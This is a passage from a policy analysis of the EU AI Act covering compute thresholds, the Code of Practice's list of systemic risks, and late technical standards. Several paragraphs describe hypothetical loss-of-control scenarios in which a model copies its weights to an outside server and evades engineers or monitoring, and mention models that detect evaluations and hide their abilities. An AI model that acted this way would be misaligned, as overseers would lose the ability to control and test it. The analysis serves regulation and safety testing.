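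That is nearly four times the threshold. A model of about 107 billion parameters trained on the same text would just reach it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives a much smaller example from the Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 for that model, which matches the guidelines' figure and is less than 1% of the threshold.

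A company can do this calculation before it starts training, and officials can check the answer against the number of chips and how long they ran. This matters because the Act requires early warning. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model's specific characteristics make systemic risk unlikely. Unlike the presumption of conformity, this presumption works against the company, which must show why the stricter rules should not apply.

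The threshold measures the compute used to develop a model rather than the danger the model poses. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities. The threshold counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so a company must include the compute a large model uses to write training material for a smaller one. But it counts only compute used before deployment. Carey notes that developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

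A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as models grow. Carey estimates that about 25 models were above it in 2025, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute used for leading models grows four to five times a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half. The threshold will then cover many models that are well behind the leaders, even though the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the leaders. The Commission can change the threshold, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

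### A biology model that escapes the rules

The threshold can also miss a model that is dangerous for reasons other than size. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a model that designs proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's chemical sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. This could help researchers design vaccines, but it might also help someone design a pathogen that evades them. The smallest of the three versions is free to download. The two larger ones are available only through an online service with safety filters.

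Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Every step must succeed for the attack to succeed, so modest improvements at several steps multiply. If a tool raised the chance of success at each of four steps by half, the chance of completing all seven would rise about fivefold, though it may still be tiny. Their judgments are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not laboratory tests. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

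An evaluation of ESM3 could test these judgments, but the Act does not appear to require one. The model's training used about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold, but this is not the main obstacle to requiring an evaluation, because the Commission could designate a smaller model. The criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output.

However, only a *general-purpose* model can have systemic risk under the Act. ESM3 can do many things, but only with proteins, and the Act does not make clear whether that is general enough. Under one recital, a billion parameters and large-scale training are a sign of generality, which would support including ESM3. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) weigh against including it. As Qureshi and colleagues explain, the criteria in the guidelines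 are more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines list models of weather or physical systems as examples that fall outside the general-purpose category.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 now. Qureshi and colleagues favour this, and would also revise the guidelines to relax the language test. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose would be a slower but firmer solution.

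Relaxing the language test might not be enough to cover the version of ESM3 that worries them most, the smallest one, which anyone can download. They say that this version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. But the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for one pass through that data, so the model would have needed about 165 passes. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed only two or three, so the figure probably belongs to that version. If so, the smallest version is also well below the guidelines' threshold of 10^23, and the Commission would have to set aside both parts of its test to include it.

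### Does "systemic risk" mean anything definite?

Carey thinks the AI Act's use of the term "systemic risk" is a more basic problem than a badly placed threshold. In finance, the term means that one failure can bring down a whole network of institutions, and the 2008 crisis gave researchers a well-documented case. Carey argues that in the Act it mostly stands for uncertainty about what the models might do. High-impact capabilities are whatever the best models can do at the time, and their full range may become clear only after release. A company whose model crosses the compute threshold therefore learns that it has a systemic risk, but not what the risk is.

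This criticism is largely right about the binding articles. Carey is less convincing in arguing that a smaller model could pose a systemic risk if somebody built it into critical infrastructure, because the rules for high-risk systems already cover safety components there. The requirement for "appropriate" cybersecurity in Article 15 is also almost as vague as "systemic risk", although engineers have far more experience of deciding what it should mean.

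Carey's second complaint is that the companies that create the risks help to define them. The Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but leaves it to the companies, the Code of Practice and future standards to decide which risks count and how much mitigation is enough. The developers know the technology best and took part in the consultation on the Code. Carey expects them to favour risks that they can measure. That resembles the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues fear, but a company could do it without bad intent. It would also shift the rules' focus towards cyber offence and away from loss of control.

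The best reply is that a fixed list of dangers would have dated quickly. The Commission's 2021 draft relied on a list of uses, and the gap in it became clear when ChatGPT was released nineteen months later. Carey gives an older example from EU fisheries law, in which legislators regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the policy because removing the largest fish weakened the breeding stock. Carey accepts that rigid rules make it harder for regulators to adapt, but still wants general-purpose models to be regulated.

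But the danger of a list going out of date is a reason to make it easy to revise, as the Act already does elsewhere. As Gasiola and colleagues describe, the Commission can add a use to the list of high-risk systems after assessing whether it is at least as risky as the uses already there. Legislators could have put the main systemic risks in a similar annex and let the Commission update it. Companies would then have known which dangers they had to examine, and elected politicians would have had to decide whether loss of control was one of them. Instead, legislators left that decision to the drafters of the Code of Practice.

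## 2024 to 2025: the dispute over which risks the Code of Practice should cover

In autumn 2024, the Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Matthias Samwald's group drew up the list of systemic risks, starting from a proposal by the AI Office. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who had signed both 2023 warnings about AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part.

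The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). *EU AI Act in Action*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists six types of systemic risk in the first draft. By the third draft there were four, which appear as headings in *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample company policy that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, based on that draft. The final text has the same four.

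| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Harmful manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | Listed | Optional | Companies must consider it |
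| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry | Part of loss of control |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains how the drafters chose which risks to cover. They looked for harm that could spread quickly, set off further harm, be hard to repair or start with a handful of people. They also applied three practical tests, which required that major international frameworks recognise the risk, that developers be able to assess it, and that someone had already shown how to assess at least part of it. These tests resemble what supporters of the cybersecurity-first view ask for, but the drafters applied them generously. A risk could pass the second test if assessment methods "can reasonably be developed", so loss of control could still be included.

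### The case against speculative risks

Some critics had objected before there was a draft. The Center for Data Innovation, part of an American technology think tank, answered the AI Office's first consultation in 2024. Its *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation* asked the AI Office to separate "actual risk from speculative risk" and to base companies' duties mainly on "known and observed risks". The Center accepted that researchers should study possible future dangers, but did not want companies to bear the main burden of preventing them.

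A rule limited to observed risks would give companies more certainty but little reason to test a new model for an ability that no earlier model had shown. It would also require more evidence than the Court of First Instance did in the antibiotics cases. The Center for Data Innovation weakened its case by asking the AI Office to follow the risk categories of international bodies and AI safety institutes. The drafters used international documents of this kind to justify their list of risks, which included loss of human oversight.

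Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data, objected in more detail in December 2024. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) criticised the first draft for giving too much space to "remote and speculative risks" that a few large developers had defined. Hugging Face considered AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons a remote concern, and thought manipulation depended too much on context to be measured in the model alone. It dismissed loss of control as "a speculative notion" that nobody had yet defined clearly or linked to a specific threat. It argued that automated AI research could at most make other risks worse and was not a risk in itself. It considered cyber offence and discrimination better grounded, though still hard to connect to measurable features of a model.

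Hugging Face expected most of the harm to come from companies and public bodies that put immature AI into essential services. A model might write faulty code for critical software and cause a failure like the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a bad update to security software crashed computers around the world. A benefits office might trust a model's summary of someone's file and wrongly refuse them support. Hugging Face proposed three replacement categories: careless use of AI in critical settings, information-security problems that grow with scale, and abuse that AI makes much easier, such as searching terabytes of data for software flaws and leaked passwords.

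Two of these three categories concern security, so Hugging Face came closer to the cybersecurity-first view than most critics did. But it also wanted research into discrimination, with independent researchers setting the priorities. Its complaint about the missing definition was fair, and the drafters later supplied one. Its leading example is weaker than it looks, because ordinary software caused the CrowdStrike outage. Like supporters of precaution, Hugging Face was reasoning from a known failure to a similar one that AI might cause, though its comparison was much closer.

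Companies objected on other grounds. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the drafters to list only risks that can be "effectively mitigated at the model level". This test could easily favour listing loss of control rather than the risks that worried Hugging Face. Only the developer can retrain a model that evades its overseers, while an employer can do a lot to prevent discrimination by changing how it uses a model to sort job applications.

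A second unsigned paper in the register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, calls the rules for protecting model weights too prescriptive. It proposes that they set goals and defer to technical standards such as ISO 27001, which is widely used for managing information security. Supporters of the cybersecurity-first view also prefer a standards-based method, but this paper aimed to give companies more freedom in how they secure their models. EuroISPA and nine other trade associations, in *Putting Simplification into Action*, attacked compulsory outside assessments, reporting duties and copyright rules, but did not mention the list of risks.

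None of these critics asked for a list limited to cybersecurity. They agreed the drafts were wrong, but a list that satisfied Hugging Face would have annoyed the companies that wanted to deal only with the model.

### How fundamental rights became optional

The sharpest dispute was over the third draft, whose critics wanted more risks on the compulsory list. The drafters had moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, attributes the change to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk is systemic only if it results from the abilities that distinguish the most advanced models. The drafters also said that other laws and the Act's own rules for AI systems dealt better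 with the remaining risks.

CDT replied that those laws leave gaps. If a chatbot built on one of the most capable models is not a high-risk system, the Act requires no assessment of its effects on rights. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires such assessments only of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT also cited research on African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. This was an effective reply because prejudice that grows with the model meets the drafters' own test, but the evidence covered only one form of discrimination.

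In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups added child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the complaint. Neither had been on the main list in December, but companies had at least committed to considering them. The groups pointed out that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a company had identified, so they could miss any risk the company overlooked. The groups wanted to lengthen the compulsory list and did not ask the drafters to remove loss of control.

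The groups also quoted the chairs as saying they made the change to keep compliance as easy as possible, by adopting a safety framework that many companies already used. This somewhat supports Hugging Face's suspicion that large developers had shaped the list. Loss of control probably stayed on the list partly because the biggest companies had already written policies on it, and not only because the drafters found the precautionary argument convincing.

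On 25 March 2025, eight politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators; Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the national governments; and members of four political groups. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) contains the full letter. The negotiators wrote that they had never intended to make assessing risks to rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", and called the change "dangerous, undemocratic".

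The negotiators argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models face the Act's stricter rules with the question of which risks providers must address. The Act uses a model's capabilities or reach to decide whether the stricter rules apply. Once they do, the provider must deal with all the systemic risks the model poses, including those to fundamental rights. They added that only the legislature may settle the essential rules of a law, so a voluntary code could not narrow them.

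Both sides can quote the Act in their support. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which is hard to read as a rule about selecting models. But the same sentence lists fundamental rights among the things that may be harmed, and the recital on systemic risk mentions discrimination. A court would give the wording more weight than the negotiators' later account of what they meant. The letter also slightly overstated the change, because it was still compulsory to assess harmful manipulation, the listed risk closest to election interference.

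Benifei told Meyer that American pressure might have played a part and that concessions would never satisfy the Trump administration. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who chaired the working group on governance, welcomed the letter's suggestions.

The drafters then made a partial concession to their critics. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Companies must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, child abuse material and intimate images. But a company has to manage such a risk only if it concludes that the risk is systemic, so it may search and find nothing it must manage. One condition for a risk to count as systemic is still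 a link to high-impact capabilities. The four listed risks are exempt from this test, because every signatory must treat them as systemic.

The chairs kept the same view of the law. In the statement they issued with the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced, they asked the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier AI capabilities.

### Cyber offence and loss of control, step by step

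Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Code sets out a procedure for doing so. A company first writes a framework explaining how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. Before it sells a new model, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. The same steps apply to cyber offence and loss of control, but the evidence a company can produce for each is very different.

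Cyber offence and loss of control have equal standing when risks are identified. Samwald and colleagues limit cyber offence to large-scale, sophisticated attacks. A person usually intends the harm in such attacks, and the main question is how much the model can help. For loss of control, a company must also assess how the model would behave when nobody wants it to cause harm.

The company next writes scenarios of how each harm could happen. For cyber offence, it might describe a criminal gang that uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, write a program that exploits it and demand a ransom. Criminals have done all of this without AI, so analysts can consult past cases to see how long each stage takes and where attacks usually fail. For loss of control, a scenario might begin with a model that writes software inside the company that built it, then copies its weights to an outside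 server, obtains computing power and avoids the engineers who try to stop it. In July 2025 nobody had a record of real cases to show how likely this was. The Code lets companies use incident data, forecasts and interviews with experts, and for loss of control they had to rely mostly on forecasts and interviews. The Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail.

The gap matters most in evaluation. A tester can give a model a practice network, ask it to break in and compare its success rate with that of human specialists. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may not have been given the right tools or instructions, so the Code requires companies to match the skill of the attackers in the scenario. Testers may also retrain the model to bring out its best performance, which is still a fair test of cyber offence because an attacker who obtained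 the weights could do the same.

A company can test some parts of loss of control this way, such as whether a model can copy itself or get past a monitoring program. But it also needs to know whether the model is inclined to do these things. Retraining is less helpful for measuring that inclination because it may change it.

A run of good results is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose testers give a model 300 chances to disobey an order to stop, and it obeys every time. With 95% confidence, the true rate of disobedience could still be as high as 1%. If customers put the model in that situation a million times, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not recognise them as tests.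 Under the Code, companies are to guard against models that detect an evaluation and hide what they can do. Such behaviour could spoil a cybersecurity test too, but there the testers can at least check a poor result by trying harder to draw out the model's abilities.

Outside evaluators should make both kinds of result more reliable. The Code normally requires companies to use them, despite the trade associations' objections, and the AI Office has since contracted for its own evaluations. A company that looks early but cannot find qualified evaluators may go ahead without them if it accounts for the added uncertainty. Companies would probably need this exception more often for loss of control, where fewer people had the necessary experience. After release, companies must also give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally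 cannot delay publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days.

The company must then estimate the probability and severity of each risk. It may use numbers, such as ranges for the percentage probability and the damage in euros, but words such as "moderate" or "critical" are enough. An insurer could question the figures for cyber offence. If a company describes loss of control as "unlikely" but "critical", an outsider has little past experience to compare that with.

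The company defines risk tiers to decide what risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. For cyber offence, one tier might cover a model that helps a beginner exploit known flaws, and the next a model that finds new flaws in well-defended systems and attacks them without help. For loss of control, one tier might cover a model that can finish a week of research alone, and the next a model that can evade the company's monitoring.

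Capability tiers help because a company does not need to know whether a model would try to escape if the model could not succeed. Once the model is able to escape, the company has to show either that its safeguards would hold or that the model will not misuse the ability, and the second is much harder to measure. A company may use other criteria for some systemic risks that tiers do not suit, but not for the four on the list, which include loss of control. The drafters therefore required measurable thresholds for loss of control before researchers had agreed on what to measure.

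Each company also sets its own thresholds. In December 2024 the drafters wanted every risk to have a tier that counted as unacceptable, at least without safeguards, and wanted companies to use a comparable scale where possible. The final text requires a company to justify its tiers and add a safety margin, but two companies could still set very different thresholds. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the drafters also dropped the performance indicators in the earlier drafts. Some indicators had mainly measured paperwork, such as the percentage of risks with a defined tier, and industry had complained that they created perverse incentives. But dropping them made it harder for outsiders to compare companies.

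To test its mitigations, a company worried about cyber offence can hire people to get round the model's refusals, filters and user checks, and count how often they succeed. Checking users does less against loss of control, since the danger may arise while the developer's own staff use the model. More relevant measures include reading the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and stopping the model from undermining other safeguards. Samwald and colleagues describe both as "emerging", and nobody yet knew how well they worked.

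Companies send the results to the AI Office in the model report, normally by the day the model goes on sale. The report must compare the risk with and without safeguards and include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see more than the scores. Officials can check whether the tests in the cyber section support the company's conclusion, but the section on loss of control will probably depend more on argument, so they must judge whether its assumptions are reasonable. A company must revise the report if new evidence seriously weakens its justification, and a near miss with its own or a similar model can be enough. Companies and officials can therefore use better evidence on loss of control when it appears, although the procedure could not supply much in 2025.

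### The security commitment

The rules for protecting model weights are much more concrete. Samwald and colleagues give a technique for each security objective. Companies should encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys in a dedicated chip, and decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory. They must check at least every six months who and what has access. To reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems, they should run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what programs inside it can reach.

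One suggested measure, limiting how fast data can leave a system, is an ordinary security control that can work against both a thief and a model trying to copy itself out. If a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, copying all its weights takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second. At a megabyte per second, it takes more than 11 days, which gives the company's security team far longer to notice. Many users could still receive their answers, because text takes up little space.

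The company must also test its defences. The Code calls for frequent simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and software that watches every network and device for suspicious activity. The company needs an independent review if its own experts are not good enough. The industry request for flexibility had some effect, because a company may replace a listed technique with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change to the AI Office.

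The required minimum covers insiders and a well-funded private group but leaves a serious gap by omitting foreign intelligence services, which have more money, more time and perhaps the strongest reason to steal an advanced model. A company must also cover any other attackers it expects, but the Code lets the company judge whether those include foreign governments. A supporter of the cybersecurity-first view could reasonably complain that the Code is too vague about a danger that security engineers understand well.

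### Who signed

The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on the safety and security chapter to comply with the Act's rules on systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

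Meta still had to comply with Article 55 after refusing to sign the Code, but it had to work out and defend its own way of doing so. xAI accepted the chapter that includes loss of control and rejected the other two, which suggests that the list of risks was not the main obstacle to signing for every company.

The signatories accepted a list that the drafters expected to become outdated. In their July statement, the chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency changes in very rare cases. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for its work. They asked the Commission to create a unit to do this.

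## 2025 to mid-2026: the technical standards arrive late

While the Code's drafters argued over which risks to list, work on the standards for high-risk systems fell behind. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025, but their joint committee delivered none on time. This was a problem for the cybersecurity-first view, which relies heavily on such standards.

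CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures that autumn. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), on 30 September the two organisations' technical board stopped registering proposals unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October the board allowed the committee to publish a standard without the usual final vote if national bodies had backed the draft at the enquiry stage. It also asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the texts.

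Skipping the vote saves time partly by postponing corrections. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that the committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If a national body pointed out that a security test missed a common attack, the committee could publish the test anyway, and companies might rely on it until the revision. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, but according to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

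Commission officials pressed the committee for the overdue standards at its meeting in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November, as trade union delegates recount in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. On 19 November, while the committee was still meeting, the Commission proposed postponing the duties that the standards were meant to support.

### One unfinished standard and one without legal effect

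The draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, was one of the late drafts. It reached the enquiry stage on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 given in its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The German standards body DIN invited comments until 15 July in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). At the start of September, Portail Qualité, a public website in Luxembourg, still listed the standard as under development. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish it on 12 January 2027.

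The committee finished its standard on quality management sooner. It covers the procedures and records a company needs to comply with the Act. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, shows that the formal vote closed in June 2026, so the committee seems not to have used the shortcut for this standard. The entry still marked the standard as "Not Harmonized" at that point, so it did not yet give a presumption of conformity.

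ETSI, a standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology, has already adopted another European standard on AI security. It adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, eight months after publishing an earlier version as a technical specification. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles for AI models and systems, including generative AI, from design to disposal. But the Commission had addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports. A company that follows the standard may well be safer from attack, but authorities do not have to presume that it complies with the AI Act.

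ETSI probably finished sooner partly because it attempted less. Its standard mostly lists practices for companies to adopt and doesn't specify how well those practices must work.

### The Digital Omnibus moves the deadlines

The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the European Union blames the delay on late standards and guidance, and on member states that were slow to set up national authorities.

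Without the Omnibus, providers of hiring software would have had to comply with Article 15 about five months before the cybersecurity standard was due to be published. They now have almost eleven months between the planned publication and the deadline, minus the time the Commission needs to check the standard and cite it in the Official Journal.

The Commission had proposed to start the duties once it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the same two dates. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the committee is late again, they could have to comply before the standard is ready.

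The delay will also have effects after 2027. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without ever meeting Article 15. But providers often update AI software, so many will probably lose this exemption fairly soon.

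In other respects, the Omnibus relies more on established compliance procedures, as the cybersecurity-first view recommends. By August 2027, the Commission must identify where other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may then limit duplicate duties, including those in Article 15. Machinery has moved almost entirely to its own safety law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2028. These changes spare manufacturers duplicate paperwork, but officials now have to judge when two sets of requirements are equivalent, and they have little to compare until the AI standard is finished.

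The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

### One requirement, from the law to the CE marking

Resistance to data poisoning is a good test of the standards route, because engineers understand the attack and Article 15 names it. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on 100,000 records of past applications collected from job sites. An attacker has planted 500 fake records in which weak candidates from one college always got the job.

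Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks. The data poisoning chapter of the draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has a heading for each of these verbs. Before choosing any measures, the provider has to describe how people will use the tool, list what needs protection, identify the vulnerabilities and threats, and decide which risks are relevant. Here the provider would list the training records as needing protection and note that anybody can upload a false application to a job site.

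It could then choose a measure under each heading:

| Heading in the draft | What the provider of the hiring tool might do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept records only from employers it has verified |
| Detect | Search for clusters of nearly identical applications |
| Respond | Quarantine the suspicious records and stop training |
| Resolve | Retrain the tool from a clean copy of the data |
| Control | Have a recruiter review each shortlist, which limits the damage if the tool is still poisoned |

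The next step is a test, which the draft covers under "poisoning resistance testing". A tester might train one copy of the tool on clean data and another on data with 500 fakes, with the defences switched on, and then give both copies the same sort of applications. The provider then uses acceptance criteria to decide whether the result is good enough. It records its measures and tests in the technical documentation and tells customers what they need to know in the instructions for use.

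An annex to the draft links its clauses to the Act's requirements. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, a provider that has followed it gets the presumption of conformity, completes its conformity assessment and adds the CE marking. An authority that suspects the tool favours graduates of that college would then have to show that the tool does not meet Article 15.

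### The missing pass mark

This chain lacks agreed acceptance criteria. If the clean copy shortlists 20% of the college's applicants and the poisoned copy shortlists 23%, no agreed rule determines whether the tool has passed. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of security. The draft promises objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate, but it also makes the right level depend on the system's purpose and setting. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The committee can still change the draft, so even a precise figure in it would not yet be binding.

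A usable pass mark would have to specify how many fake records the tester must plant, how large a change is tolerable and how many applications to try. The number of applications can decide the result, so without a minimum, a less careful provider can get a better-looking result. If the tester gives each copy 1,000 separate applications, the 95% confidence interval for the three-point difference runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 points, and the provider can report that it found no clear effect. With 10,000 applications each, the interval is about 1.9 to 4.1 points, and the effect is clear.

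Stronger defences can also remove genuine records. A filter that catches 90% of the 500 fakes leaves 50 in place. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 99,500 genuine records, it removes 1,990 of them, more than four times the 450 fakes it catches. If many of those records belong to people who went to school abroad and wrote their CVs in an unusual format, the filter could make the tool less fair to similar applicants. Security engineers therefore cannot choose the pass mark on security grounds alone.

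Other fields have solved this problem. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, describes the Commission's specifications for medical tests that detect HIV or the virus that causes Covid-19. The specifications set the number of experiments, whether a layperson or an expert should carry out the test, what to measure, and the score a test must reach, so a manufacturer can tell from its own results whether it has passed.

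Pouget and Zuhdi also explain why AI is harder. Engineers can break ordinary software into small parts, check each one, then check the combination. They cannot do this with most machine-learning systems, so they have to rely on testing the whole system. Even extensive testing may not predict how it behaves in a new situation. The driverless-car companies Waymo and Cruise had each logged more than a million miles, but their cars still had unacceptable accidents. Tests in 2025 and 2026 generally found that attackers who adapted to a particular defence against manipulated inputs could still often get past it.

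ETSI's standard does not set a numerical pass mark for poisoning either. It requires developers to test their systems before release and recommends independent testers, and a companion document gives guidance on assessing compliance. For public training data, developers must document where they got it and how they used it, and should also record when they collected it. ETSI explains that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The records let a developer who hears that a website was poisoned in March check whether it collected data there that month. But an inspector could not tell from the records whether 500 fakes would change the tool's decisions.

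### The security laws that do not depend on the AI standard

Europe's general cybersecurity laws are further along, and the Cyber Resilience Act contains some of the clearest requirements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours, and an inspector can check whether they met each deadline by comparing two timestamps.

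Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules on hiring software. Manufacturers will have to ensure that their products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

The Omnibus also adds to the AI Act an existing rule that compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. According to the recitals, this makes the link more visible without changing it.

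The link could give a manufacturer limited help if prEN 18282 is late again. The Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements are general and do not mention data poisoning, although, under a recital, manufacturers should consider it when they assess risks. The manufacturer of an AI-controlled product would therefore still have to work out how much resistance is enough, and would also have to meet Article 15's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness. The link would probably not help the provider of the hiring tool if customers use the tool only through a website, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products and the remote services they need to work, not online services in general.

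NIS2, which covers organisations in essential sectors, shows that well-understood security rules can be late too. It is a directive, so each member state had until 17 October 2024 to pass its own law applying it. The following month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to notify it of complete legislation, and in May 2025 it warned 19 of them again. Belgium was on time, but Germany's law took effect only in December 2025, so a medium-sized hospital in Liège had NIS2 duties more than a year before a similar one across the border in Aachen.

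NIS2 requires familiar security measures, and nobody considers cyberattacks on hospitals speculative. Its delays suggest that the trouble with the AI standards comes partly from how slowly the EU and its member states carry out technical law, not only from how new AI is. This does little to help the case for precaution, since the rules its supporters favor depend on some of the same institutions.

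### Who writes the standards

A long-standing complaint about regulating by standards is that industry writes most of them. Companies can pay engineers to attend years of meetings, which few charities or trade unions can afford. The emergency measures may have made this worse, because a small drafting group of already active members leaves little room for newcomers. The European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint from an organisation that had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the AI committee.

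If harmonised standards are missing, the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself. That would reduce industry's influence over the text, but *The risk of unreliable standards* objects that the procedure is even less open than standard-setting. The Commission has to consult the Act's advisory forum but can then decide the content alone, with no timetable for revisions.

A lack of expertise is a more serious problem for rights than for security. Pouget and Zuhdi found that standards writers at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that such decisions belong to the democratic process. The EU's Charter contains fifty rights, which courts in different countries sometimes balance differently. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that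 the Commission could set the thresholds with help from civil society. For example, it might require further investigation when job evaluation scores consistently differ by 20% between men and women, and set a much lower threshold for access to medical care.

Having the Commission decide on rights and engineers on security is sensible for most requirements. The division would be less clear for the poisoning filter, because the two groups would have to agree on how many genuine applicants the provider may discard to catch one fake.

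### Whether a standard gives false assurance

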